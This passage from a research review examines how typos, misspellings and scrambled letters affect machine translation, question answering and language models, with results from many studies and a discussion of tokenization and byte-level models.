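| Scrambling and keyboard errors | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one type of noise nearly removed the damage from that type but helped little with others. Training on a mixture of scrambling and keyboard errors raised the French score on natural errors by only 1.29 points, to 18.71. The German score rose by 1.57 points, and the Czech score fell by 1.48.

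charCNN's weights may explain why training on scrambled words didn't help with other errors. After this training, each filter gave nearly equal weight to all six of its positions, so it more or less added up the letters and ignored their order. That works for a scrambled word but not for a word with a letter missing or wrong. Belinkov and Bisk got a similar result from a model that represents each word by the average of its letters. Scrambling can't affect this model, which scored 34.26 on French text whether or not the words were scrambled. It scored only 4.27 with keyboard errors and 12.58 with natural errors.

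Training on natural errors gave a much better score on natural errors (36.00) but cut the score on clean text from 42.54 to 28.77. Much of this loss probably comes from how Belinkov and Bisk prepared the data. They replaced every occurrence of every word in the lookup table, so the model rarely saw the correct spelling of many common words, which appeared often in the clean test. This would also explain why the model translated misspelled text better than clean text, both in French and in German (34.59 against 25.79).

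The score of 36.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because the errors in the training and test data came from the same table. The French table averaged 2.7 misspellings per word and the training text had 5.2 million words, so most of the test misspellings could have appeared in the training data many times. Belinkov and Bisk checked that the overlap had not lowered the share of test words absent from the training data, and found that this share rose with every kind of synthetic noise but stayed about the same with natural noise. We would expect this result if most of the natural misspellings in the test were already in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a list of misspellings, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle new ones.

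### What was in the German errors

Belinkov and Bisk manually examined about 40 of the German errors to find out why the synthetic noise had prepared the model so poorly. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", which sounds the same because German speakers pronounce a final "d" as "t". Another 32% were omissions, such as "sebst" for "selbst". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern"), insertions and variant spellings.

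With a sample of 40, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 15 points. The German errors also came partly from language learners, who may spell by ear more often than native speakers.

The two main categories also overlap. "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" count as phonetic errors, but each also drops a letter. "Erfaren" for "erfahren" counts as an omission, but the missing "h" is silent. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that good synthetic errors will probably require knowledge of how a language sounds. A program that deletes letters at random could produce all three misspellings without that knowledge, but none of Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise deleted or inserted letters.

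A spellchecker did not solve the problem either. Belinkov and Bisk ran texts with natural errors through Google's spellchecker, accepted its first suggestion for each mistake it found, and translated the result with Google Translate. In French, the errors lowered the score from 43.3 to 16.7, and the corrections raised it only to 21.4. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

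### A mixture that did transfer

In 2019, Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on synthetic noise could prepare a translation system for natural errors after all. They used TED talks in the same three languages and natural errors from the same corpora, but kept those errors out of the training data. Their system was a transformer, a newer design than charCNN, but it read letters with a similar component.

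| Language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, trained on clean text | BLEU, trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.44% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | None | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.32% | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 53.74% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | None | 27.48 | 27.09 |
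| Czech | 24.53% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the highest error rates, the training recovered half of the lost German score, 28% of the French and 21% of the Czech. It lowered scores on clean text by at most 0.67 points. The gains were much smaller at error rates close to those of ordinary writing. With 2.44% of the German words misspelled, about as many as in a handwritten essay, the gain was 0.22 points, less than the drop on clean German text.

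Three changes in the training recipe could explain why this worked when Belinkov and Bisk's mixture had not:

- **Operators.** Karpukhin and colleagues deleted and inserted letters as well as swapping and replacing them.
- **Clean words.** They left 60% of the words alone, so the model kept seeing correct spellings next to wrong ones.
- **Fresh noise.** They generated new errors on each pass through the training data. The same sentence came with different typos each time, so the model could not simply memorise them.

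Only the choice of operators has been tested separately. Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with one operator at a time, then with all four, then with each operator left out in turn. They tested each model at the highest rate of natural errors. The model trained on clean text scored 12.49, and the one trained on all four operators scored 23.34.

| Operator | Trained on this operator alone | Trained on the other three |
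|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion helped most, followed by insertion, both alone and when added to the other types of noise. Substitution hurt slightly alone but added about three points to the mixture, while swaps helped alone but added almost nothing to the other three. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between the remaining letters, which forces the filters to tolerate letters in unexpected places. If so, the finding may not apply to systems without such filters.

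The ablation also changes the amount of noise along with the number of operators. Training on one operator put errors in 10% of the words, while training on all four put them in 40%. Nobody trained a model with deletions in 40% of the words, so some of the advantage of the full mixture may come from the amount of noise. To separate the three changes in the recipe, a researcher could train eight versions of one system, one for each combination of old or new operators, 100% or 40% of words misspelled, and fixed or fresh noise.

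In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) compared training on noise with correcting the text first, across several tasks. They recommend training on noise for translation, where models are large and training data is plentiful, and automatic correction for tasks with little training data, such as analysing grammar.

### Natural text has more than misspellings

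Karpukhin and colleagues' training with synthetic noise made little difference to the translation of Reddit posts in the MTNT collection. It raised the score from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and lowered it from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They call the result preliminary because they didn't try many ways of adding noise, but it makes sense if misspellings are only a small part of what makes these posts hard to translate.

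More recent language models have similar trouble with text that departs from standard English in grammar as well as spelling. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite test questions in the style of beginning English learners with eight different first languages, and added typos with MulTypo. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original text and 80.8% with 70 typos per hundred words. Rewriting alone lowered accuracy to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the first language. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, typos lowered the score from 0.784 to 0.529, while rewriting lowered it only to 0.643.

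The rewriting came from a program too, and may have changed the meaning of some questions. Still, the results suggest that a typo test covers only part of the difficulty of learners' English, and that the size of that part depends on the task. How the losses combine also varies by task. On the exam questions, the Arabic-style rewriting lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by 16.9 points, the heaviest typos lowered it by 4.9, and the two together lowered it by 21.6, almost exactly the sum. In a test of conversation, the combination lowered the same model's score by more than the sum of the separate losses.

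### The amount of noise and the type of error

Náplava and colleagues tried to separate the amount of noise from the types of error. They measured how often different groups of writers made each type of error, such as missing accents, misspellings or wrong endings, then generated text with each group's mix of errors at chosen overall rates. Across several tasks, relative performance fell roughly linearly as the share of edited words rose to 30%. Native speakers and learners of Czech make different mixes of errors, but at equal rates the two mixes harmed translation about equally.

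Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise in a text matters much more than the mix of error types. They compared only mixes that resemble human writing and share the same basic types, so their finding doesn't mean that all errors are equally harmful. Removing all the accents from informal Czech text, for example, lowered BLEU by about 10 points. Some of their generated errors also changed punctuation or word order, which goes beyond character-level noise.

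If losses grow in proportion to the share of misspelled words, differences in noise level should explain many of the gaps between results on synthetic and natural noise. A question-answering experiment in *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) allows a rough check. Three people retyped 1,190 questions without seeing what they were typing, so they could not correct their slips. The researchers also made a synthetic version by giving each word a 25% chance of a keyboard error. The synthetic version had a word error rate of 23.93%, and the retyped version 7.42%. The table shows the drop in each system's F1 score, a measure of how well the words of its answers match the reference answers.

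| System | Clean F1 | Loss with synthetic errors | Loss with retyped questions | Ratio of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 14.18 | 3.63 | 3.9 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 11.58 | 2.06 | 5.6 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 11.02 | 2.82 | 3.9 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 7.45 | 1.05 | 7.1 |

The synthetic version had 3.2 times as many word errors as the retyped one. BiDAF and BERT lost slightly more than 3.2 times as many points on the synthetic version, so the amount of noise explains most of the gap. For RoBERTa, each synthetic error seems to have lowered the score about twice as much as a real slip, although a loss of one point on 1,190 questions is too small to support a precise ratio.

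Retyping has an advantage over a lookup table because people make the errors in the sentence itself. Ravichander and colleagues classify human misspellings from a list as synthetic noise, since the tester inserts them outside their original context. By that definition, Belinkov and Bisk's "natural" errors were only partly natural. But the typists who retyped sentences could see the correct spelling of every word, so the test contains typing slips but few errors caused by not knowing how to spell a word.

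### Three kinds of typo at the same nominal rate

Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise at equal rates: naive typos that ignore the keyboard layout, misspellings from the WikiTypo dictionary, and MulTypo's keyboard-aware typos. They tested the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in English, German, French and Hindi. Each cell lists the scores in the order naive / WikiTypo / MulTypo, and a higher score means the noise did less harm.

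| Task | 10 typos per 100 words | 40 typos per 100 words | 70 typos per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56.25 / 57.65 / 55.83 | 48.83 / 50.20 / 49.30 | 40.67 / 38.80 / 43.20 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 74.83 / 73.07 / 76.58 | 63.20 / 63.62 / 64.90 | 56.20 / 52.65 / 61.85 |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 35.73 / 37.80 / 43.43 | 33.20 / 33.90 / 37.52 | 30.62 / 30.45 / 31.27 |
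| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 46.90 / 53.30 / 53.80 | 26.00 / 36.20 / 42.70 | 12.00 / 16.40 / 38.80 |
| Flores200 (translation) | 35.47 / 35.20 / 35.35 | 30.16 / 28.12 / 31.39 | 24.21 / 22.47 / 29.68 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the effect of MulTypo's keyboard-aware typos generally lies between those of the other two, and they take this as support for MulTypo's realism. But in their own results, this is true in only two of the 15 comparisons. MulTypo is the mildest in 12, including all five tasks at the highest rate, and the harshest in one.

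The Wikipedia errors are also not consistently milder than the naive typos. At the highest rate, they are the harshest of the three in every task except mathematics. Some differences are small. On the exam questions at the highest rate, for example, all three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the gaps in reading comprehension, mathematics and translation are too wide to dismiss.

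A separate comparison, which didn't include Wikipedia errors, supports part of this pattern. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, another small language model, with naive and keyboard-aware typos. The keyboard-aware typos did significantly less harm in reading comprehension and mathematics at all three typo rates, and in translation at the highest rate. The differences in the other two tasks were not significant.

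Equal rates also don't guarantee that the three kinds of noise change equally many words. MulTypo can put several typos into one word. In a text of 100 equally long words, 70 of its typos would change fewer than 60 different words, while 70 Wikipedia replacements would change 70 if each changes a different word. A dictionary can also cover too few of a text's words to reach the set rate. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues set their WikiTypo test to change 20% of words, with a limit of four per sentence, it changed between 9% and 15%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many different words changed in each condition.

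### Does number protection explain the mathematics gap?

The widest gap is in mathematics, where Gemma 3 scored 38.8 with the heaviest keyboard-aware typos, 12.0 with naive typos and 16.4 with Wikipedia errors. MulTypo, the keyboard-aware generator, never alters digits or the number words on its list, and a damaged number can make a problem impossible to solve. Zhao and colleagues say that the naive generator uses the same four operators and ignores the keyboard layout, but they don't say whether it protects numbers.

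If the noise can alter numbers, that alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a problem contains three numbers and each has a 40% chance of being altered at the highest noise rate. All three survive in about 22% of problems (0.6^3). A model that scores 38.8 when the numbers are intact, and fails whenever one of them changes, would then score about 8, which is not far from the actual score of 12.0.

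The keyboard layout is a less likely explanation. Hu and colleagues left numerals unchanged in both conditions and found that arbitrary wrong letters lowered scores by only about half a percentage point more than letters from neighbouring keys did. Their noise was different and their models were larger, but half a point is far smaller than a gap of almost 27 points.

Number protection is a poor explanation for the gap between keyboard-aware and Wikipedia errors. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues appear to have left entries with digits out of WikiTypo, so a figure such as 48 should have survived. The dictionary could still damage number words, since "four" and "for" are one edit apart, but it would have to change them often to lower the score to 16.4. Keyboard-aware typos were also milder than Wikipedia errors in reading comprehension and translation, by 9.2 and 7.2 points, though fewer answers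 there depend on a number. Other differences, such as changes of meaning or the number of words changed, must therefore also contribute.

The role of numbers would be easy to test, because cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, the published code for the generator, has a setting that switches their protection off. A tester could run the mathematics problems both ways, but switching the protection off would also allow typos in ordinary words that the list protects by accident, such as "money". A cleaner test would take the problems with naive typos and restore only the numbers. Damaged numbers would explain the gap with MulTypo if the score rose from 12.0 to nearly 38.8, but not if it barely changed.

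### Familiar misspellings

Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos may also do less harm because the model's training data contains similar ones. A misspelling such as "definately" appears on many web pages, often in sentences that make its meaning clear, while a random edit may produce a string that is not in the training data.

Belinkov and Bisk's training experiment shows how much familiarity with misspellings can help. On the same test text, the French score on natural errors rose from 17.42 to 36.00 after the model was trained on misspellings from the table that supplied the test errors. Most misspellings are far rarer in a language model's training data than they were in this experiment, so a language model probably benefits less from familiarity.

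Evidence from models trained on different amounts of text is harder to interpret. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine models on real-world errors, mostly from WikiTypo. The mT5 models lost between 2.27 and 2.95 percentage points on average, compared with 3.67 for Falcon and 4.27 for BLOOM. The researchers think the amount of training data is the main reason. mT5 was trained on 2,733 billion tokens of English, compared with 750 billion for Falcon and 112 billion for BLOOM. But Falcon and BLOOM did worse than two older models trained on less text than either, which the researchers attribute to a difference in design.

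Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results by language either. English had by far the most training text, yet seven of the nine models lost more performance in English than in any other language. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the number of English errors and the kinds of words they affected, so the number of errors may be obscuring an effect of familiarity.

The comparison on Gemma 3 has a similar problem. If familiarity mattered most, the Wikipedia errors should have done the least damage, since people made them. But WikiTypo also contains replacements that change a word's meaning, and a model can give the wrong answer even when it is familiar with the new word.

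### Experiments that would separate the causes

To isolate a cause, an experiment has to vary one property of the noise and hold the others steady.

| Possible cause | Keep the same | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words hit | The types of error and the kinds of words they fall on | The share, for example 2%, 10% and 40% of words |
| Type of error | The exact words altered and the number of edits in each | Deletion, insertion, substitution or swap |
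| Changes of meaning | The dictionary and the share of words replaced | Pairs that readers judge to be misspellings, or pairs that they judge to be different words |
| Familiarity | The word, the operator and the position of the edit | A common misspelling or one that almost nobody makes |
| Context | The misspellings and how often each occurs | Errors left in the sentences where people made them, or moved to other sentences |

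An experiment on error types would settle the question that Belinkov and Bisk's scores leave open. A tester would apply the lookup table to the French talks, note which 41% of the words changed, and put a keyboard error into the same words in a clean copy. The tester would use only misspellings that are one edit from the correct word, so that both versions have the same number of edits.

To test the effect of familiarity, a tester could compare "definately" with "definotely". Both replace the same letter of "definitely", but the first is a common misspelling and the second is rare. The tester would need several hundred such pairs and should check how the tokenizer splits each one, because a common misspelling may also break into fewer tokens. The OLMo models suit this experiment because their developers publish the training data, so the tester can count how often each misspelling occurs in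 it.

Identifying replacements that change the meaning requires human readers, who would see each Wikipedia replacement in its sentence and say whether it looks like a misspelling or a different word. If the Wikipedia errors were no more harmful than MulTypo's after the different words were removed, much of the apparent harm from natural noise in Zhao and colleagues' comparison would come from edits that were never typos.

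## How models read misspelled and scrambled words

A person who reads "gadren" sees the letters of "garden" with two swapped. Most language models receive only tokens and look up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. If "garden" is in the tokenizer's vocabulary, the model gets a single vector, which was adjusted during training on every sentence containing the word. "Gadren" is almost certainly not in the vocabulary, so a tokenizer might split it into "g", "ad" and "ren". The model then gets three vectors for pieces that appear in many unrelated words, and must infer from them together that the sentence is about a garden.

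Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. So common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. A common typo can get its own token too. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to keep "teh" in one piece than one built from edited text.

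Tokenizers also differ in how they split text with the same error. If someone leaves out the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), mBERT's tokenizer keeps the word for "day" intact and produces "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's splits it and produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

### Deleted words and wrong letters

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested whether increasing input noise makes different models get worse at the same rate. They either deleted random words or replaced random characters. They tested 18 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so that a program can compare meanings.

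An embedding model scored well if the similarity between two sentences' vectors matched human ratings. For the language models, the researchers measured how much the noise changed next-token probabilities. "Spread" in the table is the standard deviation of the models' results divided by their mean.

| | Words deleted | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean score that embedding models kept at 10% noise | 87–89% | 51–63% |
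| Spread between the embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Spread between the language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Tokens changed by one edit | 1.0–1.7 | 2.7–3.7 |

Deleting words reduced the performance of all nine embedding models almost equally, but wrong characters affected some models much more than others. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, while a wrong letter makes the tokenizer split the whole word again, and tokenizers differ in how they split it.

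They report that, at equal rates, character noise changes the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words does. Part of the gap arises because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects 10% of them. The gap is smaller in the per-edit figures in the last row of the table, which are a fairer comparison.

CANINE, a model that reads single characters, provides the best test of whether typos hurt models by changing how words are split into tokens. Tao and colleagues trained it and three token-based models with the same recipe. When 10% of characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were deleted instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

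The other evidence is less conclusive. Embedding models that share a tokenizer differed less from one another, with a spread of 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, but such models often share more than a tokenizer. The spread also shrank when the researchers grouped the same number of wrong characters into longer runs, but longer runs affect fewer words.

When deletions and misspellings changed the token sequence equally, deleting words moved an embedding about three times as far as misspelling them. Models must therefore recover much of a misspelled word's meaning from the new tokens it is split into.

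Language models can also get better at handling noisy text while keeping the same tokenizer. Further training on noisy text cut the average shift in their next-token probabilities from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. Training on text with deleted words reduced the shift caused by wrong characters just as much, so the models may have learned to tolerate disruption in general rather than to read particular fragments.

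The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had the largest shifts in these probabilities of all 18 models, and the much older Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had the smallest. A shift can be correct, because text that contains some typos is likely to contain more. The measure therefore shows that misspellings affect models differently, but not which models would answer a misspelled question correctly.

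### One model with fourteen tokenizers

Published models differ in training data, size and design as well as in their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, starting values and mixture of training text. They tested the models mainly on 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each question. The "noise" category combines typos with scanning errors, spacing errors and look-alike characters.

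In English, this noise caused an average relative drop of 15%, and the choice of tokenizer alone can nearly double the drop, from 10% with TokenMonster to 19% with Aya's. In the other languages, the average drop was 21%, ranging from 18% to 25%.

TokenMonster handled noise best, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built only from English text. It did at least as well in every language group as ByT5's tokenizer, which uses the smallest pieces, treating every byte as a token (an English letter takes up one byte). ByT5 tied for the smallest loss outside English, at 18%, but its 14% loss in English was close to average. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster's consistency helps. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats the two alike. However, its model scored lower on clean text.

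Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size does. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average drop across all kinds of alteration was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. But they name noise as the exception that changed with size, so size may matter more for typos than their general conclusion suggests.

### Reading bytes or pixels

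A typo can't produce an out-of-vocabulary word for a model that reads bytes or pictures of text, because the model has no word vocabulary. According to *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), robustness to noise was one of the earliest reasons for building byte-level models.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) compares H-Net, a byte-level model that learns how to group bytes into larger units, with a token-based model trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. Neither model was trained on text with added noise. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text, so guessing scores 25%.

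| Text | Token-based model | H-Net | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| Letters dropped | 30.7 | 34.7 | 4.0 |
| Letters repeated | 28.5 | 33.0 | 4.5 |
| Random capitals | 28.0 | 44.1 | 16.1 |
| All capitals | 43.0 | 61.7 | 18.7 |

H-Net has a large advantage in handling capitals, but with dropped or repeated letters it leads by about as much as it does on clean text. That noise was so heavy that both models scored close to chance, so lighter noise might separate them more. Still, averaging over all these conditions would make H-Net look more robust to typos than these results show, mostly because it handles capitals well.

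Knowing how words are spelled is a related skill, and the evidence that reading bytes helps with it is also mixed. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level model made from Olmo 3, a token-based model with seven billion parameters. The byte-level version far outperforms Olmo 3 on questions about the characters in words, but earlier byte-level models did not. The paper's explanation is that models acquire this skill mainly through size and training, and that byte-level models acquire it sooner.

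*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the tokens but builds each token's vector from its bytes and their positions, so that tokens with similar spellings get similar vectors. In a small model with 124 million parameters, one typo changed the predictions less than with ordinary vectors. The test had only 110 pairs of prompts and one training run. Its typos were all substitutions or transpositions, which leave the other letters in place, whereas a deletion shifts every letter after it.

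Pixel-based models read an image of the text, cut into small patches. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared one of them, PIXEL, with BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which read tokens, in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. They trained the models on clean examples and tested them with typos from MulTypo, Zhao and colleagues' keyboard-aware generator. With 40 typos per hundred words, BERT's input became almost 30% longer because the misspelled words broke into more tokens, while PIXEL's became about 1% shorter. The table shows accuracy in percent.

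| Task | Model | Clean | 5 typos per 100 words | 40 typos per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 73.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 86.1 |
| | PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 58.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 67.2 |
| | PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 57.8 |

Noise hurts PIXEL very little, but its scores without noise are so low that it overtakes BERT only on film reviews at the highest noise rate. It never overtakes RoBERTa. At a noise rate closer to that of ordinary typing, both token-based models score much higher. PIXEL is also harder to train. At the lowest and highest of six learning rates, none of its ten runs learned the inference task, while BERT learned it every time.

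A model can handle noise better without giving up tokens. On film reviews, RoBERTa lost 7.8 points at the highest noise rate, while BERT lost 18.8. The two models differ in both tokenizer and training, so either or both could explain the gap.

### Scrambled text and GPT-4

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could restore sentences whose words had been scrambled. The sentences came from recent news stories that the models were unlikely to have memorised. The scrambling moved letters within words but left digits alone, so "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". Even when all the letters of every word could move, GPT-4 removed 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals.

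GPT-4 read scrambled words about equally well whether or not the first and last letters stayed in place. The other models of the time did better when those letters stayed put, as human readers do.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models could use scrambled text to answer questions. A model can answer some questions without reading the text, so they estimated this minimum by replacing the letters with random ones. The score is then

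(*A*_scrambled − *A*_random) / (*A*_clean − *A*_random),

where each *A* is the accuracy with that version of the text. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word scrambled, which means that it kept most of the benefit of having the text.

On algebra word problems, scrambling the letters in every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. The prompts for both models included solved examples with unscrambled questions.

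### Misplaced letters and missing letters

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) compared scrambling with heavy typos on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They altered 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words that had at least three characters and contained only English letters. They left the instructions before each problem unaltered.

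In the scrambled condition, any letter of a chosen word could move. One problem begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", which unscrambles to "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber".

In the typo condition, each chosen word received a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, in that order. "Garden" might become "gaden", then "gadwn", then "gdawn" and finally "gdawkn". The final version has lost "r" and "e" and gained "w" and "k", whereas a scramble such as "dnarge" keeps all six letters.

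The table shows the percentage of problems solved. All the models in it answered without a separate reasoning phase, except DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Model | Clean | 30% of words scrambled | All scrambled | 30% of words with four edits | All with four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 1.1 |
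| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 62.5 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 69.0 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 |

Qwen3-30B solved 40.7% of the problems with every eligible word scrambled, but only 1.1% with four edits in every eligible word. Scrambling hardly affected DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy, but the model failed on a quarter of the problems when only three words in ten had four edits.

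Scrambling a word keeps all its letters, and few English words share the same set of letters, so a model that can match letters to words has most of the information it needs to identify the word. The four edits change that set by removing one letter, replacing another and adding a third. Replaced letters also slow human readers far more than misplaced ones, though the pattern is milder in people.

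The amount of damage matters as well as the kind. When Zhuo and colleagues applied only one of the four edits to each word, accuracy fell by no more than 40%, even when they altered every eligible word. Qwen3-30B therefore still solved more than half of the problems, which is more than it solved with fully scrambled text. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least. A single missing letter is often recoverable, but four edits in every word damage both the word and the words around it.

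Part of the fall to 1.1% probably occurred because some problems had become unsolvable. The noise left digits unchanged but could alter number words. "Ten" could turn into "tn", "yn", "ny" and then "nky", and nobody could work back from "nky" to the right number.

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-235B's score from 76.0% to 88.2% when 70% of words were scrambled, but lowered it from 71.6% to 58.0% when all words were scrambled. Zhuo and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

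### Two results to check

Zhuo and colleagues also retested Qwen3-30B with an irrelevant story about an arcade game, in three lengths, before each problem. Two of the results look wrong, and the researchers don't explain them in the paper or its appendix.

The paper reports an accuracy of 0.035 for the medium-length story without noise, which is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps for 0.935. Without noise, accuracy is 0.936 for the short story and 0.932 for the long one, and the medium-length story still reaches 0.614 with typos in 30% of its words.

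The other result is harder to dismiss. With every eligible word scrambled, accuracy fell from 0.407 without a story to 0.014, 0.008 and 0.010 with one. With 70% of the words scrambled, adding a story raised accuracy from 0.513 to between 0.558 and 0.583. The drop could reflect a mistake in running the fully scrambled condition or a real failure to read longer texts with no clean words left. The score of 0.407 is plausible because it lies between those of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models (0.267 and 0.622). Anyone claiming that models can read fully scrambled text of any length should rerun this condition.

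### How the models recover the text

Qwen3-30B usually wrote out a cleaned-up version of a scrambled problem before solving it. When every eligible word was scrambled, it did so in 99.7% of its answers. Zhuo and colleagues judged this version to be a correct restoration in 47.7% of all its answers and a flawed one in 52.0%. The model solved 62.6% of the problems it had restored correctly and 16.6% of those with a flawed restoration.

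These categories are not reliable. Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself to judge the restorations, and it seems to have accepted many that had lost an important detail. With four edits in every eligible word, the model solved only 3.3% of the problems it had supposedly restored. If the restorations were correct, it should have solved nearly all of those problems, as it does with clean text.

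Rewriting the problem helps the model somewhat but isn't essential. With 30% of words scrambled, accuracy was 76.0% when the model was told to rewrite the problem and 68.8% when it was told not to. With every eligible word scrambled, accuracy was almost the same under the two instructions (34.5% and 35.0%). If the model followed the instructions, much of the unscrambling must happen inside the network, before it writes anything.

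### Strange tokens with the right letters

To test whether unusual tokens alone reduce accuracy, Zhuo and colleagues left the text clean and changed only how they split it into tokens. When every character became its own token, Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of the problems, compared with 94.1% for normal tokens. When they split each word at a random point, it solved 93.5%. Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3% with single-character tokens and 93.2% with random splits, compared with 93.6% for normal tokens.

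Unusual tokenization therefore explains only a few points of the loss for these large models. Tao and colleagues trace the effects of character noise to tokenization, but the two studies measured different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

Tao and colleagues mainly explain why models differ. With 10% of characters replaced, their embedding models lost between 37% and 49% of their clean scores. Tokenizers could explain much of the variation within that range without explaining most of the 37% loss common to all the models.

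A typo also changes both the letters and the tokens. Zhuo and colleagues tested clean text with unusual tokens that still spelled the right words. In misspelled text, a wrong letter may combine with correct ones to form a token associated with a different word. Their experiment doesn't rule out harm from such tokens.

Model size also helps explain why the studies' results differ. The nine embedding models have between 23 and 335 million parameters, and small language models do become less accurate when text is split into unusual tokens. With one token per character, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on clean arithmetic problems fell from 58.9% to 24.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 85.3% to 58.6%. Larger models seem to have learned which letters make up which words, so splitting a familiar word differently has little effect on them.

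A more direct test would give a model the same misspelled text twice, once with its usual tokens and once with one token per character. A much higher score with the character tokens would mean that misleading fragments cause much of the drop in performance, while roughly equal scores would mean that the wrong letters themselves are the main problem.

### Word form and context

*Word Form Matters* tests whether three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, recognise a scrambled word from its letters or from the sentence around it. The researchers chose words of at least ten letters that normally form a single token. They kept the first and last letters and shuffled a run of letters in between, so that "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They then compared the model's internal vector for the intact word with its vector for the last token of the scrambled one. A similarity of 1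 means the vectors point in the same direction.

At the first layer, the fragments had nothing in common with the original word. The similarity rose through the later layers, coming close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters had been shuffled but reaching only about 0.5 when all of them had. Replacing the surrounding words with underscores made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on word form, whereas people turn to context when the letters aren't enough.

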